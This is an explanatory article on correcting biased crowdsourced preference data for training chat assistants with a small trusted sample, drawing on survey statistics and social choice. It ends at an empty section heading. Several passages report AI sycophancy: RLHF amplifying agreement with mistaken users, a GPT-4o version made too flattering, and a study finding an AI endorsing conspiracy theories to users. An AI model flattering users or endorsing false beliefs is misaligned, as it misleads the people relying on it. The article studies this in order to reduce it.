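# Using a small trusted preference set to correct a large crowdsourced one

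## The two sets of judgements and the ways the large one can be wrong

Companies that build chat assistants train them partly on human opinion. A person reads a prompt and two candidate replies and picks the better one. The developer stores the prompt, the replies, the choice and who made it as a preference comparison. Developers can collect these comparisons quickly. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert shows how developers collect preferences through a side-by-side test inside ChatGPT, the public voting site Chatbot Arena (where voters may declare a tie) and a simple thumbs-up button. Some developers let another AI model do the judging, which is even cheaper.

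The people who give crowdsourced judgements are often not the people a developer wants to hear from, and they may be answering a slightly different question from the one the developer has in mind. Better judgements are expensive and slow to collect, so there will only ever be a few of them. Survey statisticians often face the same situation, with a huge convenience sample and a small careful one, and they have worked out several ways to use the small sample to correct the large one.

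The *crowd set* is the large, cheap collection of comparisons whose judges or items were not drawn by a known random procedure. The *trusted set* is the small collection whose judges, items and procedure were chosen so that it can serve as the standard for correction. The *target population* is the people, prompts and replies that the corrected data should represent.

Statisticians make a related distinction between probability and nonprobability samples. *Use of nonprobability samples for official statistics, state of the art* (Pfeffermann and Sverchkov, 2025) defines a probability sample as one in which every unit in the population has a positive chance of selection. The usual methods of inference also require that chance to be known for each unit selected. Someone who had one chance in a thousand of selection can then be weighted to represent a thousand people, and the weighted estimates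 are right on average. Nobody knows the chance that a given person votes on Chatbot Arena, and for most people it is practically zero, so a crowd set is a nonprobability sample. A trusted set may or may not be a probability sample, and the closer it is to one, the fewer assumptions the correction needs.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking the latest sources, and the judge prefers that reply. The record contains no measure of how much better it was. To get from many such records to a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

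P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is an unobserved score, called the reward, for a reply to a given prompt. If replies A and B have equal rewards, a judge has a 50 percent chance of preferring A. If A's reward is one unit higher, the chance is 73 percent. Fitting the model means choosing r to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means maximising the average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. In practice r is a language model whose output layer is replaced by one that produces a single number, and developers call it a reward model.

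The developer then trains the assistant to earn high reward, with a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually the assistant as it was before this stage. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its ideal solution, as Liu and colleagues set out, the trained model gives each reply its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(r/τ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where τ is the strength of the penalty.

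A modest error in the comparisons can grow considerably at this point. Suppose 62 percent of judges choose a reply that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing reply earns a reward lead of log(0.62/0.38), about 0.49. With τ = 0.1, a model that used to give the two replies equal probability now favours agreement by e^4.9, or about 134 to 1. A model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right is called sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this effect mathematically to a specific bias among the people who label the comparisons.

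Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Its derivation turns the ideal solution around, so that the reward equals τ times the log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a reply, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both replies and drops out of the comparison. The developer can therefore train the assistant directly on each pair by minimising

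−log σ( β [ log π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref the reference model, and β plays the part of τ. A bias in the comparisons now passes into the assistant with no separate reward model in between for anyone to inspect or adjust.

### One question, two estimates

A developer wants to know how often people, on reflection, prefer a reply that agrees with a mistaken user to one that corrects the user. This share is the *target quantity*, which statisticians call the estimand. Suppose the true share is 50 percent, but the judges in a crowd set of 100,000 comparisons chose the agreeing reply 62 percent of the time. The developer can also afford 500 trusted comparisons.

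These figures are invented, but the size of the gap is realistic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded the replies in three public preference datasets for how far they agreed with the user. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the less agreeable one from the share in which it was the more agreeable one. Across all claims, the margin was small, at 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, which would be a split of about 62 to 38 if there were no ties. For the same kind of claim, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and minus 2.3 in Community Alignment, so the preference for agreement varies considerably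 between datasets. The replies in these pairs also differ in other ways, so the margin cannot isolate the effect of agreeableness.

An estimate can be wrong through bias or variance. *Bias* is its average error if the developer repeated the whole collection many times. *Variance* measures how much the estimate would change between repetitions, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. Total error is usually measured by *mean squared error*, which is the squared bias plus the variance. If every comparison is an independent draw and the trusted set has no bias, the two sets compare as follows.

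| | Comparisons | Bias | Standard error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd set | 100,000 | 12 points | 0.15 points | 0.0144 |
| Trusted set | 500 | 0 | 2.2 points | 0.0005 |

Both rows understate the error because they assume that comparisons are independent, when one judge usually supplies many of them. Even so, the 500 trusted comparisons have about one twenty-ninth of the crowd's mean squared error. Adding 9.9 million crowd comparisons would leave the crowd's figure at 0.0144, because nearly all of it is squared bias. Yang and Kim (2020) explain in *Statistical Data Integration in Survey Sampling* that a simple random sample has variance but no bias, while a very large nonprobability sample has almost no variance but has a bias that depends on how strongly participation correlates with the answer. The crowd's usual 95 percent interval, 61.7 to 62.3 percent, is very narrow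 and far from the true value.

Discarding the crowd set would be sensible if the developer needed only this single number, but a reward model has to score replies on every sort of prompt. Spread over 50 topics, the trusted set has ten comparisons per topic, and the standard error of about 16 points makes each topic's estimate close to useless. The crowd set has 2,000 comparisons per topic and a standard error of about one point. If the crowd's bias is much the same from topic to topic, the crowd set's pattern across topics is useful even though its overall level is wrong.

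### Who judged, what they judged, and how the question was put

Survey researchers use a standard framework, total survey error, to list what can go wrong between a question about a population and a published figure. *TED-On* (2019) divides these errors into measurement errors, where the recorded answers are not the true ones, and representation errors, where the respondents do not represent the population. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) applies the framework to the labels that train AI systems. It argues that labelling is similar enough to a web survey that it also needs accurate answers and a suitably diverse set of people giving them. A later short course, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), adds the question of which items get labelled at all, which seldom arises in surveys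 of people.

For preference data this gives three sources of error, and any one of them could produce the whole 12-point gap in the example.

**Who judged.** Suppose half the target population picks the agreeing reply 70 percent of the time and the other half picks it 30 percent of the time, for an average of 50 percent. If four in five crowd judges come from the first half, the crowd's figure is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 percent. This is selection bias, which Eckman and colleagues attribute to a correlation between how likely people are to take part and how likely they are to give a certain answer. Their example is a health insurance survey that hands out invitations in doctors' waiting rooms. An unrepresentative crowd does no harm if the trait that makes it unrepresentative is unrelated to the answer, as may be roughly true when people label photographs of cats. This is less plausible for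 opinions. Eckman and colleagues cite findings that conservative labellers flag anti-Black language less often, and that age and education affect whether a labeller sees a comment as an attack. They also note that 22 percent of the labellers behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, were Filipino and another 22 percent were Bangladeshi.

**Which prompts and replies.** Even if the judges are a perfect cross-section of users, the crowd's figure can be wrong because of which comparisons they judge. Suppose half of users' mistakes are trivial and half are serious, and people prefer the agreeing reply 65 percent of the time for trivial mistakes and 35 percent for serious ones. The true figure is then 50 percent, but if nine in ten crowd comparisons concern trivial mistakes, the crowd's figure is 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 35 = 62 percent. This is also selection bias, but in the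 items rather than the judges. The mix matters in real data too, though not always in the same direction: Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the margin for agreeable replies rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points between low-stakes and high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Developers also skew the mix on purpose. According to the 2026 course, machine-learning practitioners oversample rare cases to help a model generalise, whereas a survey needs cases at their true frequency.

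**How the question was put.** Finally, the crowd's figure can be wrong even when the judges and items are both right. Suppose half the judges would, on reflection, side with the correction, but the interface asks for a quick click and 24 percent of that half click on the pleasanter reply. The crowd's figure for the pleasanter reply is then 50 + 0.24 × 50 = 62 percent. This is measurement bias, and survey research has identified many causes of it. A respondent has to understand the question, recall what is relevant, form a judgement and fit it to the available options, and people take shortcuts at each step. Layout alone can change the result. In an experiment that Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter present, the share labelled as offensive language ranged from 52 to 59 percent across five designs of the same task.

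A judge asked for a preference may also have no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is true of many judges on questions of value. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Random inconsistency would mostly have cancelled out, so the inconsistent answers must have leaned one way. A consistent judge may still measure the wrong thing, since one who always reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" will pass any test of repeatability. There is also a gap between what people say they want from an AI system and what they prefer while using it, which *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) raises in connection with sycophancy. The target quantity is defined "on reflection", which puts considered preferences ahead of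 those people have during use.

Adding annotators does not remove the errors they share. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes a label as the true value plus an error that comes from the item's difficulty, the annotator's consistent tendencies and the circumstances of the moment. Averaging over more annotators cancels out the effect of circumstances. It cancels out consistent tendencies only if they balance out in the population the annotators come from, and it does not correct the error on an item that misleads everyone.

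The remedy depends on the cause. If the wrong people judged, a developer can give more weight to the under-represented half, which returns the 62 percent to 50. If the crowd judged the wrong items, weighting the items corrects the figure in the same way. If the interface drew out quick reactions, weighting by judge or by item will not help, because in the example the distortion is the same for every group of judges and every type of item. A developer cannot tell from the 62 percent which of these happened. Comparing two crowd sets does not settle it either. Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differ in their people, prompts and instructions, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the measured preference to all three.

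### What the trusted sample supplies

Survey statistics offers two designs for bringing in a careful sample, and they differ in what that sample records. Leedy and Kim (2026), in *Data integration using propensity score weighting under missing at random*, work with the more frugal one. The probability sample records only characteristics, and the outcome appears only in the nonprobability sample. In the other design both samples record the outcome. Translated to preference data:

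| Design | Trusted sample records | Crowd set records |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics only | traits of people or items | the same traits, and judgements |
| Judgements in both | traits, and judgements | the same traits, and judgements |

Under the characteristics-only design, a developer might draw 500 real conversations at random and note the topic and the stakes of each, without asking anyone which reply is better. This shows how the crowd's mix of items differs from the real one, and weighting can then correct the mix. Yang and Kim list two assumptions that this requires. Among people or items with the same recorded characteristics, participation must be unrelated to the answer, and every kind of person or item must have some chance of getting into the crowd set. The thumbs-down button probably violates the first assumption, since a user may press it because the reply was annoying. Beaumont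 (2025), in *Handling non-probability sample data*, a talk at a United Nations webinar, mentions a third assumption in passing, that the outcome in the nonprobability sample is observed without error. That may be close enough to true for official statistics on university degrees, but assuming it for quick clicks on flattering replies means ignoring one of the three problems.

When the trusted sample also contains judgements, a developer can examine the crowd's error instead of assuming its shape, and can estimate the average error and subtract it (residual correction). At the same webinar, Breidt called the design without trusted judgements data integration and the design with them data fusion. He recommended fusion whenever possible because, he said, inferences are always safer when both samples record the outcome. His example was a US survey of recreational fishing for species such as tuna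 and sharks. Field staff visited some sites and days drawn at random and others they chose themselves. They found at least one eligible trip on 50.1 percent of the visits they chose, compared with 29.7 percent of the random ones. The same interviewers used the same form throughout, so the two samples differed only in how the visits were selected.

Preference data is seldom so clean. The developer usually changes the question on purpose for the trusted set, by giving judges more time or telling them that the user is mistaken, and often changes the judges as well. The raw gap between 62 and 50 percent then combines the effects of every difference between the two sets. To separate these effects, the developer needs both the crowd and the trusted judges to compare some of the same pairs of replies, drawn from real conversations. Ideally, a few crowd judges would also answer the careful version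 of the question.

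## Deciding whose judgement the trusted set should represent

In the running example, crowd judges chose the agreeing reply 62 percent of the time when the true share was 50 percent. The 50 percent is "true" only because the developer has already decided whose preferences count, and at what moment. If the target is what the site's voters preferred when they voted, 62 percent is already correct. If the target is the considered opinion of the adult population, the crowd's figure is 12 points too high. If the target is the judgement of the developer's own staff, and they would pick the agreeing reply only 20 percent of the time, the crowd's figure is 42 points too high.

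A developer who corrects the crowd therefore relies on an argument with three premises:

1. The target population is the right one for the question.
2. The trusted set represents that population.
3. The crowd and the trusted judges answered the same question.

If all three conditions hold, the gap between the two sets is the crowd's error, apart from sampling error, and removing it brings the data closer to the judgement that ought to count. Data can help test whether the trusted set represents the target and whether the questions match. More comparisons will not settle whether the target is the right one, because that is partly an ethical question.

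### A dose, a tone and a political question

The main candidates are the developer's staff, subject experts, a representative panel of the public, the system's actual users, and the same users after they have had time to reflect. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives three reasons a developer might listen to any of them. Under *extension*, annotators apply the developer's own views to cases the staff have no time to judge, so the staff can overrule them freely. Under *evidence*, annotators help the developer find something out, such as a fact about the world or what a community thinks. Under *authority*, annotators' judgement counts because of who they are, as it would in a small legislature drawn at random from the population.

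If two replies recommend different doses of a medicine, at least one is wrong, whatever anyone prefers, so the trusted judges should be people who can check the doses, such as pharmacists using a reference book. A panel representative of the public would reproduce the public's mistakes. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that accuracy should be judged by external standards instead of approval, because people who judge outside their expertise treat fluency, confidence and length as signs of quality. By the same reasoning, the pharmacists' judgements are only a stand-in for the facts, and the developer should check them against clinical evidence where it exists.

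However, some questions in medicine are not factual. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asked laypeople which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and notes that medical professionals might decide differently. Doctors can predict better than the public how long each patient would live with the transplant, but this does not settle whether a younger patient should come first. Experts therefore have a much weaker claim to decide that question alone.

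Whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral is a matter of taste. Coyne gives the developer the strongest claim, since the product and the reputation belong to the company, though annotators may know more about what customers like. Users also have a claim because they read the replies, but their preferences differ. Sepúlveda Coelho (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the PRISM data and found outright disagreement over how human-like a model should be. A developer can avoid much of this problem by letting each user choose a tone, since it then doesn't have to favour one population's preferences.

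Coyne's example of a contested political question is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Coyne would let a representative panel decide, even though there is a fact of the matter, because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Who won is a fact that no vote should change, but whether the assistant should discuss the subject at all is a question of policy. A panel drawn at random has a better claim to decide that policy than the staff, whom nobody elected, or political scientists, who have no special insight into how much politics people should get from a chatbot. Kazeev and Phan would draw the line in much the same place, with fixed minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, and room for people to disagree about values once those are met.

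A reply about vaccine mandates can involve a factual claim, a tone and a political judgement. A click on the better reply combines a rater's opinions of all three, and no later correction can fully separate them. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate judgements on each, from different people if necessary.

### Users now and users later

A company that sells an assistant will often want to please its users, but "our users" is not yet a precise target. Suppose a tenth of users account for 60 percent of conversations, and these heavy users prefer the agreeing reply 80 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for everyone else. The overall preference for the agreeing reply is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40 = 44 percent if each person counts equally, and 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 percent if each conversation does. The crowd's 62 percent is far too high by the first measure and slightly too low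 by the second. Current users also exclude people who tried the product and gave up on it, so they are a poor target for a developer who wants to know what would win those people back.

It also matters when people are asked. Training on immediate approval is risky, as OpenAI found when thumbs-up data helped make a version of GPT-4o too flattering. Asking the same users again later seems an attractive alternative. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation at the time, and again when a related email suggested that they might have acted on it. Over two weeks, eight participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Most of the conversations were about homework. Trust ratings changed for 40 conversations and fell for 32 of those. Of the five qualities rated, only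 trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence because running five tests makes a chance result more likely.

The participants' explanations are more useful than the p-value. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer applied. That discovery made the later rating better informed, and waiting two days without it might not have changed the rating.

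*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives some idea of when reflection fails. The study used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025 for signs that users had acted against their own values or taken on false beliefs. Some users had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives and regretted it immediately. Others had come to believe conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, and most of them expressed continued belief instead of regret. Such cases were rare, with actions against users' own values in about one conversation in 5,500 and false beliefs in about one in 2,100, although the researchers could count only cases visible in the conversation itself. A developer who waits for users to reflect will catch the regretted messages but miss most of the false beliefs, which have to be judged by someone who knows the facts.

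People can also be wrong about their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants often explained their choices by concerns about quality and personalisation, but these did not predict which emails they wanted AI help with. Having people judge the actual replies again is therefore safer than asking them what they value in general. The developer also has to choose when users' preferences are measured. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as a person's support for what happened, judged from their preferences at some later time T, so a different T can give a different answer. "Users two days later, after checking the reply against a source" is a usable target because it specifies the time and what users do before judging, which "users on reflection" does not.

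### The HUMAINE study

A public panel has the best claim to judge contested political questions and some claim to judge many others. The HUMAINE study is a useful guide to how such a panel might work and how much its members would disagree. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports the results. The three researchers work for Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants, and used it to recruit 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They balanced recruitment across 22 demographic groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country. Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side, for at least three turns. The participant then chose a winner or declared a tie on four specific qualities and overall. The study collected 119,890 of these judgements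 across 28 models.

The analysis extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties. For a particular judge, let η be model A's advantage over model B. It is the difference in the two models' general skill, plus an adjustment for the judge's age, ethnicity and politics. Then:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

A larger ν means more ties, and each quality has its own ν. To score the models for the whole population, the researchers averaged the group adjustments, weighting each by its group's share in the census.

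Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models. Further down, the order depended more on who was judging. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A crowd of young enthusiasts would have overrated it relative to the whole population, even if no judge made a mistake.

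Ranks exaggerate small differences between closely matched models, though, so these shifts look larger than the differences in judgement behind them. According to Prolific's later report, *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models up to June 2026, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1 percent of how individuals judge. A slight tilt across thousands of people is still enough to move a model several places. Results differed much more by judging style. Some people picked a reply that won on every quality, some decided on one or two qualities, and some chose a reply despite marking it down on something. For the most frequently compared pairs of models, the winner's share of votes differed by 25 to 40 points between these styles. Developers cannot recruit by style, however, because Prolific infers it from the ratings.

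A trusted set of 500 comparisons from a panel with the right mix of ages gives a reasonable average for the population, but that average may not describe any one age group. Splitting the set into three age groups leaves about 167 comparisons in each, with a standard error of 3.9 points. Splitting it into 22 groups leaves about 23 in each, with a standard error of more than 10 points, which is too imprecise to correct a 12-point bias. The developer can measure one average, or a few large groups less precisely, but not every group that might object.

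Matching the census also does not guarantee that a panel represents the public. HUMAINE's participants had signed up with Prolific and chosen to take part, so they are still a nonprobability sample by the definition in the previous section, although a much more carefully chosen one than the voters on Chatbot Arena. Treating them as the public means assuming that a 60-year-old who does paid online studies likes the same replies as other 60-year-olds of similar ethnicity and politics. That assumption may be reasonable for recipes but is possibly a poor one when the subject is how much people trust AI. The study also covers only two countries, so it cannot represent a worldwide user base.

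### Whether both sets answer the same question

HUMAINE's tie rates are relevant to the third premise. Participants declared a tie 10 percent of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65 percent of the time when comparing the same models on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become about equally safe, or that everyday conversations give people little occasion to judge safety. Either way, a vote for the better reply overall is weak evidence of which reply deserves more trust. If the crowd chose the better reply overall and the trusted judges chose the more trustworthy one, both groups may have answered correctly, and their disagreement is not the crowd's error.

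Ties also reduce the effective size of a trusted set. With 500 comparisons, a tie rate of 10 percent leaves 450 with a winner. A rate of 65 percent leaves 175, which raises the standard error of the winning share from 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points. Forbidding ties would not recover the lost information, since judges with no preference would have to make one up. Petrova and colleagues recommend putting people in specific situations that call for the quality in question, such as advice on a high-stakes decision. For a trusted set on safety, that means choosing prompts where a careless reply could do harm.

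Annotators may read a word like "helpful" in different ways, so identical wording does not guarantee that they are answering the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that their disagreement then looks like a clash of values when the fault is in the question. The right response is to clarify the question rather than personalise the model to each annotator. Sepúlveda Coelho found conflicting definitions even of truthfulness, which nearly everyone says they want.

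The instructions can also change whose judgement the developer collects. As Coyne explains, asking which reply best fits company policy invites annotators to guess what the staff think. Asking whether most people would find a reply offensive invites them to predict public opinion. Asking whether the system should be able to produce it invites them to decide for themselves. Even with a perfect public panel, a developer that asks the company-policy question could end up paying for an estimate of its own staff's views.

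### Does correction turn public disagreement into noise?

A critic may say that this procedure lets developers get the answer they want. The developer picks the trusted judges, declares their view correct and then removes any public opinion that differs from it. In the example from the start of this section, the staff would choose the agreeing reply 20 percent of the time and the public would choose it 50 percent of the time. Correcting the crowd's rate from 62 percent to the staff's 20 percent removes 12 points of error and 30 points of real public opinion, and nobody who sees only the corrected data can tell how much of each was removed.

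Some developers have selected annotators for agreement with their own staff. Coyne quotes the InstructGPT researchers, who wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and tended not to hire annotators who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. They were open about this, and Coyne is more worried about a developer who advertises public input while still selecting annotators who agree with the staff. The public then appears to share responsibility for the result without having had much say in it. Minorities similarly lose influence when a developer removes outlying annotators or averages their answers with everyone else's.

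The strength of this objection depends on the question. If the public disagrees with pharmacists about a dose, the developer should treat the disagreement as error, and Kazeev and Phan openly accept that their floor rules out a great many actual preferences. On tone, the developer's own preferences also count. On whether an assistant should discuss a contested election, the critic is right that a staff-curated set should not overrule the public. But the crowd is just the people who took part, on a site and under instructions that the developer also chose, so leaving its preferences uncorrected is not a democratic alternative.

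One reply is to publish who could take part, how the developer selected them, what instructions they received, and which judges or answers the staff removed. Outsiders can then see whether judges had to agree with the company to be included. Publication alone does not give the panel authority. According to Coyne, the panel must also be chosen by a random or representative draw, and the developer must agree to be bound by the result.

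Another option is to keep several trusted sets, perhaps pharmacists for doses, users for tone and a public panel for political questions, or separate panels for groups that are known to differ. Disagreement between panels then stays visible, but each panel's results are less precise. Splitting 500 comparisons equally between three panels raises the standard error from 2.2 to 3.9 points for each. Someone also has to decide which panel governs a prompt that covers all three subjects. Coyne acknowledges this problem and suggests applying the same framework again to ask who should settle such conflicts. This is reasonable, but someone must still choose whose judgement to use for that question.

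The developer should also say in advance what would lead it to revise the trusted set. Otherwise, its staff could find fault only with panels whose results they dislike. Two independent random panels of 500 will differ by up to about six percentage points through chance alone in 95 percent of cases, so the developer might reopen the matter if a second panel, recruited by someone else, differs by more than that. It might also do so if a large group turns out to prefer the opposite reply. Participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* changed some of their moral choices within days, and their choices alone did not explain why. A developer should therefore measure this ordinary drift before treating a later change as a shift in public opinion.

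### Adding up people who disagree

Even if a perfect random sample of the right population answers the right question, the developer still has to combine people's conflicting answers into one score for each reply. Different ways of combining them can give different winners.

A political question could get three replies, which are a direct answer, a summary of both sides and a refusal. If 60 percent of people rank them in that order and the other 40 percent put the summary first, the refusal second and the direct answer last, the direct answer beats each alternative by 60 to 40. But the summary has a higher average win rate. It is preferred to the direct answer by 40 percent of people and to the refusal by everyone, so it averages 70 percent, against 60 percent for the direct answer.

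Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that fitting a Bradley-Terry reward to the individual votes ranks replies by exactly this average, as long as the reward model is flexible enough and has enough data. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule, and it puts the summary first. Many developers instead record only the majority's choice for each pair before training. This amounts to ranking replies by how many head-to-head contests they win (the Copeland rule), which puts the direct answer first. A processing step that looks purely technical has changed the winner, even though the people and their opinions are the same.

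The Borda result also depends on which replies are compared. Without the refusal, which nobody ranks first, the direct answer wins by 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues raise the related problem that language models tend to produce many near-duplicates of the same answer, and adding more of them can change the learned rewards. So even if a developer samples the judges perfectly, sampling the replies differently can change the result.

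Neither rule guarantees anything to a large minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, studies this for rankings of whole models, using a condition from voting theory called local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, no more than 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. For a top three, this means that no more than a third of users prefer the same excluded model to all three.

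They describe two populations choosing among six models, a to f. In one, 60 percent of people rank them from a to f and 40 percent rank them in the reverse order. In the other, opinions are much more mixed, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Every pair of models gets the same share of votes in both populations, so a Bradley-Terry ranking lists a, b and c as the top three in both. That list includes everyone's favourite in the mixed population. In the divided one, 40 percent of people prefer f to all three, which is more than a third, so the list is unstable.

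To see whether this could happen in practice, Haghtalab and colleagues built a simulation from votes on LMArena, the platform behind Chatbot Arena. They took the 20 highest-ranked models and created 20 clusters of users, one for each of the largest categories of prompt. Each cluster's typical ranking of the models matched the votes in its category. When users stayed close to their cluster's typical ranking, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five both violated local stability. With more variation within clusters, only the top five did, and with a great deal of variation there were no violations. The researchers' own ranking methods were stable throughout. Because the users are simulated, and people who ask about the same subject are assumed to share a ranking, which is a strong assumption, the results don't show how many real voters the leaderboard fails.

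The condition matters when a developer is choosing a handful of models or personalities to offer and wants most people to find one they like. It does not constrain a developer who offers everyone one assistant with one style of reply, because with k = 1 no minority is large enough to violate it. A developer choosing several options needs to know which judgements came from the same person, and each person has to compare several of the options. Pooled totals for each pair of replies are not enough, because they are identical in the divided population and the mixed one.

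## Drawing and labelling the trusted set

Once a developer has decided whose judgement should count, it has to recruit people and choose replies for them to judge. Suppose the target is the assistant's current users, counted equally, and the question is still how often they prefer a reply that agrees with a mistaken user. The developer needs a list of users to recruit from and a list of conversations in which a user got something wrong. Anyone missing from the first list cannot be selected. A mailing list for product news, for example, probably leaves out most casual users.

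### Lists, draws and strata

The developer then draws people and conversations at random and records each one's probability of selection. If it draws 500 conversations from a million with equal probability, each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection. The developer should also randomise which judge sees which pair and which reply appears on the left, since some people favour whatever they read first.

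Refusals weaken this design. The developer knows each user's chance of being invited, but not their chance of accepting. If only one user in ten accepts, the trusted set has much the same weakness as the crowd set. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to invite fewer people, pay them properly and follow up with those who don't answer than to send out ten times as many invitations.

A simple random draw can also include too few cases of a particular kind. If 5 percent of conversations are in Swahili, a draw of 500 will contain about 25 of them on average, but could easily contain 16 or 34 by chance. The developer can avoid this by dividing the list into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number from each. Language and prompt type are sensible strata because answers are likely to vary with them. Stratifying also makes the overall estimate more precise. In the earlier example, trivial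 and serious mistakes are equally common, and people prefer the agreeing reply 65 percent of the time when the mistake is trivial and 35 percent when it is serious. Drawing exactly 250 of each gives the same precision as about 550 comparisons drawn without strata.

The crowd should then judge the same 500 pairs through its ordinary interface. The trusted judges must not see the crowd's answers. If an AI judge takes the crowd's place, the developer must keep these pairs out of its training data, or it will look more accurate than it is. In the running example, the results might look like this:

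| | Trusted judge chose agreement | Trusted judge chose correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd judge chose agreement | 210 | 100 | 310 |
| Crowd judge chose correction | 40 | 150 | 190 |
| Total | 250 | 250 | 500 |

The crowd chose agreement 62 percent of the time and the trusted judges 50 percent. The mix of prompts can't explain the gap because both groups saw the same pairs. The table also shows more disagreement than the two totals suggest. The groups disagreed on 140 pairs, or 28 percent, but in 40 of those the trusted judges chose agreement and the crowd didn't, which reduces the average error to 12 points.

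### How many comparisons, and from how many people

For a share near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.98/√n, where n is the number of independent comparisons. With 500 comparisons, the margin is plus or minus 4.4 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes 2,401 comparisons. A set of 500 is large enough to detect a 12-point error, but not to measure it to the nearest point. Sets of this size are common in research. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), which combines human labels with a language model's predictions, uses 500 judgements (five on each of 100 sentences), 300 comments and 450 labels in its experiments.

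Comparisons from the same person are not independent, however. Someone who likes warm replies will tend to choose them every time, so that person's twentieth answer adds less information than a stranger's first. Survey statisticians measure this with the correlation ρ between two answers from the same rater. If each rater makes m comparisons, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.1 sounds harmless. It corresponds to raters whose personal rates of choosing agreement vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Yet it has a large effect when each rater does a lot of work:

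| Raters | Comparisons each | Total | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 357 | 5.2 points |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 172 | 7.5 points |
| 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 229 | 6.5 points |

Those 25 raters can never provide the equivalent of more than 250 independent answers, however many answers they give, because the limit is the number of raters divided by ρ. To exceed it, the developer needs more raters.

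The best number of comparisons per rater also depends on the cost of recruiting. If a new rater costs $20 to find and train, and each comparison costs $2, a standard survey formula gives the best number as √((20/2) × (1 − ρ)/ρ), which is between nine and ten. A budget of $2,000 then pays for 50 raters with ten comparisons each, equivalent to about 263 independent comparisons. With twenty comparisons per rater, the same budget would pay for more comparisons in total, but they would be equivalent to only about 230 independent ones.

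The same arithmetic applies when several people judge the same pair. If two people's answers about a pair have a correlation of 0.3, then 500 answers from five judges on each of 100 pairs give about as much information as 227 independent comparisons. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that, under certain assumptions about binary comparisons, a large enough budget is better spent on new items than on repeat labels. Repeat labels are still useful when the developer wants to know which pairs people disagree on.

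### Taking more from the difficult prompts

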